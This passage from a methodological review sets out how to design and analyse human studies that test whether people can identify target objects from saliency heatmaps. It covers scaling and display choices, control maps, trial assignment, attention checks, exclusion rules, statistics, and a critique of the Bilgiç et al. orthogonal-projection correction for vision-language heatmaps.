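The raw "sheep" map is weak everywhere, as a user would hope for a picture without sheep. Its highest value is 0.08, compared with 0.80 in the "dog" map. After the software divides each map by its own maximum, the horse in the "sheep" map is as bright as the dog in the "dog" map, and most participants will answer "horse". If both maps are divided by 0.80 instead, the "sheep" map is almost blank and participants can correctly answer "None of them". Dividing each map by its own maximum usually does less harm when the target is present, because the target's map often already has a high value somewhere.

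A common scale has to be set separately for each method, because methods produce values in different units. Within one method, the size of the values may also vary between photographs for reasons unrelated to the target. One solution is to set the top of the scale at a high value that the method reaches on a separate set of photographs, and use that scale for all of the method's maps in the study. If the intended users will see maps that software has rescaled one by one, the study should show those, because users will make the errors they cause. Testing both displays is better still. If accuracy on absent-object trials rises sharply with the common scale, the raw values contained useful information that rescaling each map removed.

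The popular rainbow colour scale, which runs from blue to red, is brightest in the middle, so a medium value in yellow may catch the eye more than a high value in dark red. Zhao and colleagues used a scale that gets steadily brighter from dark red to yellow. An opaque overlay hides the objects that participants have to name, while a very transparent one mixes with the photograph, so the same value looks different on a brown horse and a white dog. Zhao and colleagues partly solved this by showing the plain photograph beside the overlay. Opacity should be the same for every method.

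A threshold hides low values, and a simple function describes both this and the related step of cutting off high values. For a map value $t$ between 0 and 1, a lower limit $p_0$ and an upper limit $p_1$, the displayed value is

$$T(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le p_0\\ \dfrac{t-p_0}{p_1-p_0} & p_0<t\le p_1\\ 1 & t>p_1\end{cases}$$

Limits of 0 and 1 leave the map unchanged. If both limits are equal, the map becomes a mask in which each location is either on or off. In the rescaled "dog" map above, a mask with a limit of 0.2 shows the dog and the horse equally, and participants can only guess. With a limit of 0.3, only the dog remains and the answer is obvious. Researchers should therefore fix the limit before they see any answers.

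### What the graphical-perception study found

Zhao and colleagues tested how much such display choices matter. They had 90 people judge whether saliency maps aligned with an object, and the participants knew which object it was. According to the instructions, the highlighted area should cover most of the object, stay mostly within it, and include its most characteristic parts.

Each participant saw one of three types of display, with 30 people per type. A mask showed only the locations above a threshold, a contour plot drew five levels as curves, and a heatmap coloured every location. All the maps came from Grad-CAM on one network, ResNet-50. Forty-nine participants came from Prolific, a recruitment website, and 41 were college students. They passed a short qualification test, then completed 60 trials in about an hour for $10.

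The trials were split equally between three types of alignment. To sort the maps, Zhao and colleagues compared the salient area $S$, where the map was above the midpoint between its lowest and highest values, with the object's true area $G$. They used two measures:

$$\text{object coverage}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{saliency coverage}=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|S|}.$$

An overestimating map covers at least 75% of the object, but at most 25% of its salient area lies on the object. An underestimating map covers at most 25% of the object, and at least 75% of its salient area lies on the object. For a partially aligned map, both percentages are between 35% and 65%. Overall alignment was measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the salient region $S$ and the object region $G$ divided by the total area they cover together.

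In each trial, participants saw nine versions of one map in a 3 × 3 grid, with different thresholds or limits, and selected every version that captured the object well. The main result was the number selected, from zero to nine. Zhao and colleagues chose the grid because answers in early tests with one picture at a time varied widely and depended on the order of the maps. Most matching studies show maps one at a time, so they may have the same problem.

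The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how participants responded to better alignment. For each 0.1 increase in IoU, participants accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours and 0.80 more with heatmaps, but only 0.44 more with masks. They seem to have used the finer gradations in contours and heatmaps to discount weakly highlighted areas, which a mask shows at full strength. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly, though participants rated contours as more mentally demanding.

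People were more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.59 versions of the overestimating maps and 2.41 of the underestimating ones. The average for overestimating maps was 4.24 when they were shown as contours, 3.90 as heatmaps and 2.63 as masks.

Zhao and colleagues also expected the spread of values within a map to matter. They measured it with entropy, which is low when a map has one compact bright area and high when many different values are scattered across the picture. People tended to accept fewer versions of high-entropy maps, especially overestimating ones. The overall estimate was −0.48 ± 0.80, which is weak evidence by itself, but a second analysis found a clear negative effect for masks and contours. Entropy did not interact with the type of display as expected. The object's shape had no effect on how people responded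 to the displays or alignment types, although they accepted slightly more versions when the shape was complex.

The second analysis concerned which of the nine versions people accepted. With masks and contours, people preferred higher thresholds for maps that overestimated the object and lower thresholds for maps that underestimated it, which brought the visible area closer to the object. With heatmaps, the lower limit $p_0$ mattered most.

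These results concern whether people accept a map for an object they already know. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately chose ambiguous maps, so the effects may be smaller with clear ones. The results still show that comparing one method's masks with another's heatmaps partly measures the effect of the display. Because people tolerated overestimation, asking them whether the maps look right is a risky way to choose a display. They may accept a map that doesn't identify its target.

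### Control maps

A method's score of 70% on easy photographs might be close to the best possible result or far below it. Researchers can better judge which if they also show participants control maps in the same colours and with the same question.

Random maps provide a lower bound, which is the score people reach when the map contains no information about the target. Their blobs should be about as large and soft as those in the real maps. Otherwise participants will recognise the random maps as noise and answer "None of them", which could give these maps a perfect score on trials where the object is absent. If random maps score well above chance on trials where the target is present, participants can infer the answer from the photographs or the choice of targets.

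A stricter lower bound is how often participants answer "dog" when they see the map for another target, such as a horse. If 80% answer "dog" to the dog map and 75% answer "dog" to the horse map, the target accounts for only five percentage points, even if random maps score 30%. The two rates will be the same if the method ignores the target, and the horse map will rarely lead to "dog" if the method separates the two animals well. This control often needs no extra trials, because a study that uses both animals as targets already collects these answers.

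A map made from the object's outline gives a practical upper bound on accuracy. Researchers trace the object by hand or take its outline from a dataset, fill it with a high value and blur it to match the other maps. When the object is absent, they use a blank map. If people get only 85% right with outlines, the other 15% reflects confusing names, difficult photographs or inattention rather than a flaw in any saliency method. Participants can also mark the objects. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people used a mouse to mark the regions of artworks that they considered relevant to a named class, such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary". Outlines score highly but contain no information about the model, so a saliency method that matches their score is not necessarily faithful.

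*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) used a random control with prototypes instead of heatmaps. Prototypes are example images of the visual features that a classifier responds to, which *ProDG* makes with an image generator. Participants saw a photograph and chose between the real explanation, with prototypes that started from the most strongly activated classes, and a control with prototypes that started from random classes. On ImageNet, they picked the real explanation 73% of the time, significantly more often than chance. However, this result rests on only three photographs, and a random class may look so different from the photograph that the choice is easy. Accuracy was lower on bird species, which Borycki and colleagues attribute to the species looking very similar. A control that uses a similar class is more demanding than a random one.

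### Keeping the answer options out of the maps

The saliency method may compute the map from the photograph, the model and the prompt for the target, but it should not use the names of the distractors in the answer list.

A method that is given the answer options can adapt its map to the test. Suppose it receives "horse", "dog" and "sheep", and removes from the text vector for "dog" whatever that vector shares with the vectors for the other two names. The resulting map shows what distinguishes a dog from a horse and a sheep, which is what the participant needs to know. Someone who uses the method on a new photograph has no such list and may get a worse map. If so, the score overstates how well people can identify targets in ordinary use. It is also unfair to compare the method with one that did not receive the list. This problem affects half of the maps in the user study by Bilgiç and colleagues.

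The list of answer options can also affect how the maps look. If researchers divide all maps of a photograph by the highest value for any option, the brightness of the "dog" map depends on whether "horse" is on the list. Using a scale from a separate set of photographs avoids this. Researchers should also choose the distractors before they look at the maps, or they may end up with ones that the maps happen to rule out.

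The rule still allows researchers to use the model to choose the options. Kim and colleagues took most of their four classes from those the model scored highest, which made the task harder without changing any map. To check for a violation, researchers can replace the distractors, compute the map again and compare the two versions, which should be identical apart from any randomness in the method. If a product always gives its saliency method a list of alternatives, a study can do the same, but then every method in the comparison needs the same list, and the result applies only to users who have such a list.

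## Assigning trials and reporting correct-answer rates

After choosing the maps and answer options, researchers decide who sees which map and how to count the answers. Either decision can change a method's score by several percentage points, which is often as large as the difference between two methods.

### Who sees which map

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees maps from only one method. Kim and colleagues used this design, with 50 participants for each combination of method and task. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) randomly assigned 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool to one of eight explanation methods or to a group without explanations. Participants get used to one kind of map, as the user of a single product would, and nothing they learn from one method carries over to another.

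The drawback is that people differ a great deal. On correctly classified birds, participants in the study by Kim and colleagues averaged 71.2% with Grad-CAM and 45.6% with BagNet, but individual accuracies had standard deviations of 33.3 and 28.0 points. With 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{33.3^2}{50}+\frac{28.0^2}{50}} \approx 6.2 \text{ points.}$$

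Dividing 180 people evenly among nine groups leaves 20 in each. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be 9.5 points. A gap of ten points would therefore be hard to tell from chance differences between the groups, but the gap of 25.6 points is about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

*StudyAlign* (2025), a paper on software for web-based user studies, describes the within-subjects design, in which every participant sees every condition and the order varies between participants. A careful participant then raises the scores of all methods about equally, so the difference between methods is much less noisy. Prabhakaran and colleagues used this design and randomized the order of the maps.

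Participants shouldn't see the same photograph under two methods, though. Someone who has just seen a sharp red patch on the dog will remember it when a blurred map of the same scene appears, and may choose "dog" again out of habit or "horse" for variety. Rotation prevents this. Researchers divide the photographs into as many sets as there are methods and move the methods along by one set for each group of participants. Here is a rotation for 60 photographs, two saliency methods and a control made from object outlines:

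| Participants | Photographs 1–20 | Photographs 21–40 | Photographs 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Grad-CAM | RISE | Outline |
| Group 2 | RISE | Outline | Grad-CAM |
| Group 3 | Outline | Grad-CAM | RISE |

Each participant sees 60 different photographs and all three kinds of map. Across participants, each photograph appears equally often with each kind. The targets should rotate too. With three targets per photograph, there are nine combinations of target and map type, so a full rotation needs nine groups of participants.

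Trial order needs similar care because people learn, tire and compare each map with the last one. *Improving Low-Vision Chart Accessibility via On-Cursor Visual Context* (2026) gives an example with three viewing aids and three versions of a test. It uses all six orders of the aids, and each test version occurs twice with each aid. One version always comes second, so the study can't separate that version's difficulty from the effect of practice, but this doesn't favour any of the aids. In a matching study with short trials, a computer can shuffle the order for each participant.

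The buttons for "horse" and "dog" should also swap places at random. *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues, 2022) points out that if a new method always appears on the right, participants may guess which method is new or get into the habit of clicking on the right. It also advises against labels such as "our method", since participants may try to please the researchers.

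Rotation is the better choice for most matching studies because gaps between saliency methods are often small. Separate groups make sense when a method takes time to learn, or when seeing one method would change how people read another.

### Practice and qualification trials

Participants need a few practice trials to learn what the colours mean and that "None of them" is sometimes correct. Laboratory studies can include a lot of practice. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), participants completed 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures before sorting distorted ones into 16 categories. They also named all 16 categories on the response screen, to rule out misunderstandings. That much practice is too much for an online study with 30 scored trials. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) used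 three practice trials, one for each type of task.

Practice trials work best with maps made from object outlines, because participants learn to answer from the highlighted area without learning the quirks of any method under test. In one practice trial, the target object should be absent from the image and the map should be blank.

Researchers can turn practice trials into a qualification test by requiring a minimum number of correct answers. This keeps out people who misunderstood the task, but the results then apply only to people who can pass. A test built from Grad-CAM maps would select participants who read Grad-CAM well and give that method an advantage.

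### Attention checks

Some online participants click at random to finish quickly. Attention checks, which are trials so easy that anyone who looks will answer correctly, help identify these participants. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend inserting the checks at random positions and making them look like the other trials, so that participants can't recognise them.

Bilgiç and colleagues added one check to 30 scored trials, a heatmap that overlapped closely with its object, and excluded participants who answered it incorrectly. The pass rate was 98%. A random clicker has a one in three chance of passing a three-option check, so if all the failures came from random clickers, about 3% of participants were clicking at random and about 1% of participants did so and still passed, which does little harm. If 20% had been clicking at random, nearly 7% of all participants would have been random clickers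 who passed.

More checks catch more random clickers, but a strict limit also removes careful participants who make one mistake. Suppose a careful participant gets each check right 95% of the time. If a study requires three correct answers out of three checks, a random clicker passes 3.7% of the time and the careful participant passes only 86% of the time. If it requires at least four out of five, the clicker passes 4.5% of the time and the careful participant 98%.

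For preference studies, where no answer is wrong, Bylinskii and colleagues suggest repeating some trials to check whether participants answer consistently. They caution that people acting in good faith may answer at random when a trial is hard to judge. A matching study should therefore use outline maps on clear photographs as checks and leave these trials out of the scores.

The catch trials in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) guarded against a shortcut rather than inattention. People had to find the odd one out among three images, normally the original picture and two scrambled versions. They could have succeeded by looking for the original, so after every ten trials the researchers showed two originals, one of them mirrored, and one scrambled image. In a matching study, absent-object trials similarly guard against naming whichever object has the most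 red on it. Unlike the catch trials, these should count toward the score, because noticing an absent target is part of the task.

### Exclusion rules

Researchers should write down who they will exclude before they see any answers. Otherwise they can, even without meaning to, drop the participants who spoil the result. The plan in *Physion* (2021), a study of how well people and models predict physical events, is a good model. It excludes a session if the participant

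- gives the same yes-or-no answer more than 12 times in a row, or alternates for at least 24 trials,
- gets fewer than four of ten familiarization trials right,
- has an average accuracy more than three standard deviations below the median for that type of scene, or
- is slower than the median by three standard deviations, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers also planned to repeat the analysis with the excluded sessions included. By contrast, *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026), in which people classified ambiguous figures such as the duck–rabbit, reports removing one of 40 participants for "unrealistic response patterns", a rule that nobody else could apply to new data.

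Exclusion rules from other experiments may not suit heatmap studies. The duck–rabbit researchers also dropped answers that took less than 150 milliseconds or more than five seconds, which affected under 3% of any participant's trials. Prabhakaran and colleagues report a median decision time of 6.78 seconds for their fastest method, so a five-second limit would have removed more than half of its answers. A participant who repeatedly answers "None of them" may also be answering honestly after getting several blurred maps in a row. Rules based on accuracy in the scored trials are riskier, because they remove the people who couldn't read the maps and so raise the score of a poor method.

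### Feedback after each answer

Bilgiç et al. and Prabhakaran et al. showed participants the correct answer after every choice. This let the researchers ask for a rating of the map, but the feedback also trained participants as the study went on.

A saliency method could produce "dog" maps that always light up the top edge of the picture and "horse" maps that always light up the bottom edge. Neither map points at an animal, so participants start by guessing. After seeing a few correct answers on the screen, an observant participant will learn the pattern and get nearly everything right. The final score shows that the maps contain information about the target, but a new user who isn't told the correct answers could not have extracted it. With real maps, people may learn subtler clues, such as that faint, scattered red usually goes with "None of them", or that about a third of the targets are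 absent.

Showing every method to every participant doesn't remove the problem, because feedback helps most with methods whose errors follow a pattern people can learn. The rise in accuracy over the 20 trials of Iyer and colleagues' frame-matching study suggests that people can learn quickly.

Other perceptual studies restrict feedback to practice. The researchers who used catch trials gave no feedback during the test, "to prevent the supervision signal". In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, participants heard a beep after errors in practice, but in the experiment they saw only their overall performance after each block of 80 trials. Kim and colleagues revealed scores after the whole task. Researchers who want ratings of maps with a known target can collect them in a second round, after participants have made all their choices. If a study did give feedback,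 a plot of accuracy against trial number will show how much people learned, and the first few trials are closest to a new user's experience.

### Correcting for guessing

Accuracies from studies with different numbers of options are not directly comparable. A common correction assumes that participants know the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guess evenly among the $m$ options on the rest. The correct-answer rate is then

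$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m},$$

and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

The rescaled score is 0 for chance performance and 1 for a perfect score. The 40% that Kim and colleagues quote for four options becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. A score of 60% with two options sounds much better, but it also becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20, a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

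The corrected value is less certain with two options than with four. With 250 independent trials, both raw percentages have a standard error of 3.1 points, or 0.031. The correction divides this by 0.75 for four options and by 0.50 for two, giving standard errors of 0.041 and 0.062. At this level of performance, a two-option study therefore needs more than twice as many trials as a four-option study to reach the same precision.

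Participants usually have partial knowledge, which the correction for guessing ignores. Someone who can always rule out two of four options, and guesses between the others, scores 50% and gets a corrected score of 0.33 without ever knowing the answer. The correction also assumes even guessing, but real participants favour large objects and familiar names. Corrected scores can even be negative, so they can't always be read as the share of answers participants knew. For example, the 44.44% that Selvaraju and colleagues found for Guided Backpropagation becomes −0.11. The correction doesn't change the order of the methods within a study, so it is only worth using for comparisons across studies, alongside the raw percentages.

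### Uneven use of "None of them"

The guessing correction ignores differences in how readily participants choose "None of them". Signal detection theory can separate this readiness from the ability to read the maps. It assumes that each map seems to the viewer to point at something more or less strongly, and that this impression is stronger on average when the target is present. Participants name an object when the impression exceeds their threshold.

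Let $H$ be the share of present-object trials on which a participant names either object, right or wrong, and $F$ the share of absent-object trials on which they name one. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%) \approx 1$. Two numbers then describe the participant:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

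The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well a participant distinguishes present from absent targets. The criterion $c$ is positive for participants who hesitate to name an object and negative for those who name one readily.

Suppose a strict participant names an object on 69% of present-object trials and 16% of absent-object trials, while a lenient one does so on 93% and 50%. Both have a $d'$ of 1.5, so they are equally good at the task. If the object is absent on half of the trials, the strict participant is correct 77% of the time and the lenient one 72%. If it is absent on a third of the trials, the strict participant is correct 74% of the time and the lenient one 79%. Which participant scores higher therefore depends on the mix of trials.

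The criterion can also differ between methods. If software makes all of one method's maps brighter, participants will name objects more often on both kinds of trial, which lowers $c$ and may leave $d'$ unchanged.

These numbers don't measure whether participants named the right object. To measure that, researchers can take the present-object trials on which participants named an object and report how often it was the target, where chance is 50%. If a participant has an $H$ of 100% or an $F$ of 0%, $z$ is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the shares.

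### Answers by target type

A simple table of answers reveals most of this without any theory. Take the photograph of a horse and a dog, with "horse", "dog" and the absent "sheep" equally often as the target, and these invented results for two methods:

| Target | Answers with method A | Answers with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100% "horse" | 50% "horse", 50% "None of them" |
| Dog | 100% "dog" | 50% "dog", 50% "None of them" |
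| Sheep (absent) | 40% "horse", 60% "dog" | 100% "None of them" |
| Average correct | 67% | 67% |

Both methods average 67% correct, or 0.50 after correction for guessing, but their errors differ. Method A separates the two animals perfectly, but it also highlights one of them when the user asks about a sheep that isn't in the picture. Method B never falsely indicates a sheep, but its maps are so weak that people miss half of the animals that are there. Method A is the better choice for finding out which animal a score refers to, but whenever an object is absent, it would mislead someone using the map to check whether the object is in the picture.

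The average also depends on how often each target appears, so a researcher could change which method scores higher without changing the maps. If the target were absent in one trial out of ten, A would score 90% and B 55%. If it were absent in half of the trials, A would score 50% and B 75%.

Accuracy by target type would be enough to tell A from B, but the wrong answers can help show how a method fails. If participants had answered "dog" to half of method B's horse maps and "horse" to half of its dog maps, method B's accuracies would be the same, but the maps would be showing that an animal was present without showing which one. That fault would need a different fix, so the table should include all the answers. It should also separate results for the more prominent object in each photograph from those for the less prominent one, to reveal any bias towards large objects.

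### Repeated people and repeated images

The usual standard error of a percentage, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, assumes $n$ independent answers, but answers in a matching study are not independent. Someone who misreads the colour scale will make the same mistake in many trials, and if the dog in a photograph is half hidden, nearly everyone will have trouble with it.

The design effect measures how much this matters. Let $n_i$ be the number of answers per image and $\rho$ the correlation between two answers about the same image. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

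$$1 + (n_i - 1)\rho.$$

In the study by Bilgiç and colleagues, 200 people each completed 30 scored trials using a set of 50 images, for a total of 6,000 trials, or 120 per image. If we assume a correlation of 0.10 between answers about the same image, the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.10 = 12.9, so the 6,000 trials give about as much information as 465 independent ones. At an accuracy of 67%, this raises the standard error of the overall average from 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

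Recruiting more people hardly helps, as the following designs show for the same correlation.

| Design | Trials | Answers per image | Design effect | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 50 images | 6,000 | 120 | 12.9 | 465 |
| 400 people, 50 images | 12,000 | 240 | 24.9 | 482 |
| 200 people, 100 images | 6,000 | 60 | 6.9 | 870 |
| 200 people, 300 images | 6,000 | 20 | 2.9 | 2,069 |

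With 50 images and a correlation of 0.10, the effective number of trials cannot exceed 50/0.10 = 500, however many participants take part. Adding images is usually better than adding participants, because it takes little work beyond selecting the images and making their maps. The correlation of 0.10 is only a guess, and researchers should estimate it from a pilot study. The 6,000 trials would be equivalent to about 1,780 independent trials if the correlation were 0.02, but only about 240 if it were 0.20.

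The table concerns a method's overall accuracy, but comparing two methods on the same images can be more precise, because a photograph that is hard for everyone lowers both scores. The remaining uncertainty comes from images on which one method does unusually well or badly. For a first check, researchers can use a spreadsheet to calculate the difference in accuracy between the two methods on each image, then treat the 50 differences as their data. If these average 8 points with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25/√50, or about 3.5 points.

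Kim and colleagues similarly calculated each participant's accuracy and compared the average with chance. For BagNet on misclassified birds, the average was 32.0%, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points. The standard error is therefore 2.9 points, which puts the average 2.4 standard errors above the chance level of 25%. This standard error accounts for repeated answers from one person but not for the choice of birds, and another set of photographs might have given a different result.

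### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects logistic regression handles people and images together. Let $P_{jik}$ be the probability that participant $j$ answers correctly about image $i$ with method $k$. The model is

$$\log\frac{P_{jik}}{1-P_{jik}} = \beta_k + u_j + v_i + w_{ik}.$$

The left side maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, with 50% at zero. The term $\beta_k$ is the method's general level, $u_j$ is the participant's skill, $v_i$ is how easy the image is, and $w_{ik}$ is how much better or worse than usual the method does on that image. The model treats $u_j$, $v_i$ and $w_{ik}$ as random draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero and estimates how widely each varies. With $\beta_k = 0.7$, an average participant has a 67% chance of answering correctly on an average image, and a participant with $u_j = 0.5$ has a 77% chance.

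Researchers sometimes leave out $w_{ik}$ to make the model easier to fit. This assumes that the gap between two methods, on the stretched scale, is the same for every image, and it may make the reported uncertainty too small. The model should also allow the level $\beta_k$ to differ between present and absent targets, because a single level per method would hide the contrast between methods A and B.

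This model lets the probability fall below the chance level of $1/m$, all the way to zero. A version with a guessing floor is

$$P_{jik} = \frac{1}{m} + \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_k + u_j + v_i + w_{ik})}}.$$

If the terms in the exponent add up to zero, the probability is halfway between chance and a perfect score, or 67% with three options. A floor at chance makes sense when useless maps lead people to guess, but it can't describe maps that mislead them. For example, Method A's accuracy on absent targets is 0%, and this model can't go below 33%. Researchers should check the table of answers first, and use the ordinary logistic model wherever accuracy is clearly below chance.

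### How many trials a comparison needs

In the naming study by Prabhakaran and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 91.7% and MorphoSHAP 89.7%. The 976 trials make about 244 per method if they were split evenly. Treating the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.917\times0.083}{244}+\frac{0.897\times0.103}{244}} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval for Grad-CAM's lead of 2 points runs from about −3 to +7 points, before any allowance for repeated people and images. The data don't establish which of the two is better. Grad-CAM's lead of 10.1 points over PartitionSHAP is 3.3 standard errors by the same calculation and is much more likely to be real.

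Researchers can do this calculation in reverse before the study. They choose the smallest difference that would matter to them and estimate the two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ from a pilot. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent trials. To distinguish 60% from 70%, that is about 350 trials per method. To distinguish 89.7% from 91.7%, it is about 3,300, over thirteen times as many as in the study.

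Researchers then need to multiply these numbers by a design effect for the comparison. If a pilot suggests a factor of 2 and each participant judges six maps per method, the 350 trials become 700, which takes about 117 participants. To also detect a difference of this size on absent targets, when these make up a third of the trials, researchers need three times as many participants or a larger share of absent targets. For complicated designs, it is easier to simulate answers from the mixed-effects model with different numbers of people and images, and count how often the analysis finds the difference.

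### Reporting checklist

A report on a matching study should include:

- the number of people recruited, excluded and analysed, where they came from, and what they were paid;
- every exclusion rule, when the researchers fixed it, how many people or trials it removed, and the main result with nobody excluded;
- the number of photographs, maps and answers per map, with totals that agree with one another;
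- how the researchers assigned maps to people, whether anyone saw a photograph twice, and how they ordered the trials and answer options;
- the instructions, practice trials and attention checks, and exactly when participants learned the correct answers;
- the wording of the question, the answer options, the chance level and the result of any run without maps;
- a table with the number of times participants gave each answer, for every method and target type, including control maps;
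- accuracy for each target type with a confidence interval, and the weights behind any overall average;
- the difference between methods with a confidence interval that allows for repeated people and images, the formula of the model, and its estimates of how much people and images vary;
- the smallest difference the study was meant to detect, and how the researchers arrived at the number of people and images;
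- the maps themselves and a data file with one row per answer, giving the participant, photograph, method, target, options, choice, response time and position in the sequence.

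## How 200 people read heatmaps from vision-language models

Heatmaps for vision-language models often highlight an object that the prompt doesn't name. In June 2026, Bilgiç and colleagues proposed a mathematical cause for this error and a correction, which they tested in a matching study with 200 participants. People identified the target more often from the corrected maps. It is less clear how much of this improvement would carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers made the corrected maps using a list of the objects in the photograph, and those objects were also the answer options.

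### How one word's map leaks into another's

CLIP turns every prompt into a vector, which the researchers scale to length 1. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "horse". The "dog" vector is then the sum of $c$ times the "horse" vector and a remainder $u$ at right angles to it:

$$t_{\text{dog}} = c\,t_{\text{horse}} + u.$$

Suppose that a saliency method is linear in the word vector. This means that doubling the vector doubles the map, and that the map for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their maps. If $M(t)$ is the map for the vector $t$, then

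$$M(t_{\text{dog}}) = c\,M(t_{\text{horse}}) + M(u).$$

The "dog" map therefore contains $c$ times the "horse" map. Bilgiç and colleagues call this linear semantic leakage and call the unwanted part a ghost signal.

For example, suppose a method has a vector for each region of the photograph and computes the map's value there as the dot product of the region's vector and the word's vector. Let $c$ be 0.6, close to the average of 0.59 between ImageNet names, and let the region showing each animal have the same vector as the animal's name. The "dog" map then has a value of 1.0 on the dog and 0.6 on the horse. If "sheep" also has a cosine of 0.6 with both words, the "sheep" map has a value of 0.6 on each animal, although there is no sheep in the picture. Software that divides each map by its maximum will colour both animals bright red in the "sheep" map.

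The equation shows that the "dog" map shares a component with the "horse" map, but the "dog" map may still not visibly highlight the horse. The other component, $M(u)$, can be negative there and cancel the shared one. In the example, $M(u)$ is zero on the horse because the horse's region matches its word exactly, but regions in real photographs won't match their words exactly.

Bilgiç and colleagues count a map for an absent object as hallucinated only if its average value is at least as high as that of the map for the object that is present. Leakage alone never meets this definition in a picture with nothing but a dog that matches its word, because the equation makes the "sheep" map 0.6 times the "dog" map, so its average is always lower. Leakage can still mislead people, because they see the rescaled colours and not the raw averages.

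### Removing the shared part of the query

The correction, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), changes the word vector before the saliency method uses it. To correct the query "dog" for "horse", OSP subtracts 0.6 times the "horse" vector, which leaves $u$. This remainder has a length of $\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.8$, so OSP divides it by 0.8 to bring it back to length 1:

$$r = \frac{t_{\text{dog}} - 0.6\,t_{\text{horse}}}{0.8}.$$

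The new map has a value of (1 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.8 on the dog and (0.6 − 0.6 × 1)/0.8 = 0 on the horse. The correction lowers the map's value on the dog by a fifth and removes the horse entirely. The table also includes "horse" corrected for "dog", and "sheep" corrected for both animals.

| Query | Dog before | Horse before | Dog after | Horse after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
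| "Horse" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Sheep" (absent) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With a linear method, the corrected "dog" map equals the old "dog" map minus 0.6 times the "horse" map, all divided by 0.8. So a researcher could get the same picture by making both maps as usual and combining them this way. The result shows where the photograph matches "dog" in a way that "horse" does not account for.

In practice OSP works with a longer list of words, which Bilgiç and colleagues call a dictionary of semantics. A procedure named orthogonal matching pursuit chooses which of these words to remove:

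1. It finds the dictionary word whose vector overlaps most with what is left of the query.
2. It recomputes the remainder so that it is at right angles to every word chosen so far.
3. It repeats both steps for a set number of rounds, between 2 and 32 in the main experiments, and scales the final remainder to length 1.

OSP skips dictionary words whose similarity to the query is above a limit, because removing them would also remove most of the query's meaning. If "puppy" had a cosine of 0.95 with "dog", for example, removing it would leave a remainder of length 0.31, and scaling that back to 1 would triple any accidental detail it contained. In an experiment with synonyms in the dictionary, those the limit didn't exclude lowered the average overlap between maps and objects (mean IoU) by 1.33 points.

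### How well the theory fits the five methods

The equation holds exactly for few of the study's five saliency methods. Grad-CAM is linear until its final step, which sets negative values to zero, but Bilgiç and colleagues' formula omits this step. Their formula also takes the gradient with respect to the text vector, which would give the same weights for every prompt. Their proof that Grad-CAM is linear uses the same gradient, so it doesn't work as written. The original Grad-CAM takes the gradient with respect to the feature maps, which gives weights that do change linearly with the text vector.

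LeGrad averages the gradients of the score with respect to the attention weights in all layers, and is linear as the researchers write it. AttentionCAM multiplies gradients by attention weights in the last layer only and drops the negative products. CheferCAM does this in every layer and multiplies the results together, so the ghost signal enters many times and no longer adds up in a simple way. DAAM uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and records the attention between a word and each location in the picture. For a real photograph, the researchers add a little noise and record the attention while the model removes it. Those attention weights come from a softmax, a nonlinear function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1, so DAAM is not linear either.

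Bilgiç and colleagues answer that OSP rotates the query only a little, and that any smooth function is nearly linear for small changes. But in the worked example, the old and new queries have a cosine of 0.8, which is a rotation of 37 degrees, and removing more words increases the angle. For CheferCAM and DAAM, the better argument is that OSP improved their benchmark scores on average.

Leakage also predicts that similar words should produce stronger false highlights, and they do, but only slightly. The correlation between word similarity and the strength of the map for an absent object was 0.35 for Grad-CAM, 0.29 for DAAM, 0.23 for AttentionCAM, 0.22 for LeGrad and 0.18 for CheferCAM. The p-values are all below 0.0000001, which rules out chance, but they imply roughly 1,000 pairs per method, and with that many pairs even a weak correlation gives a tiny p-value. DAAM, which uses a softmax,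 has a higher correlation than LeGrad, which is linear, so the methods that fit the theory best don't follow its prediction most closely.

Bilgiç and colleagues write that cosine similarity directly controls hallucination, and that its severity can be predicted from the words alone. But the correlations are low, so leakage is probably one cause among several, and a user who knew only the two words would be poor at predicting how strong a particular false highlight is.

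### From rating explanations to identifying targets

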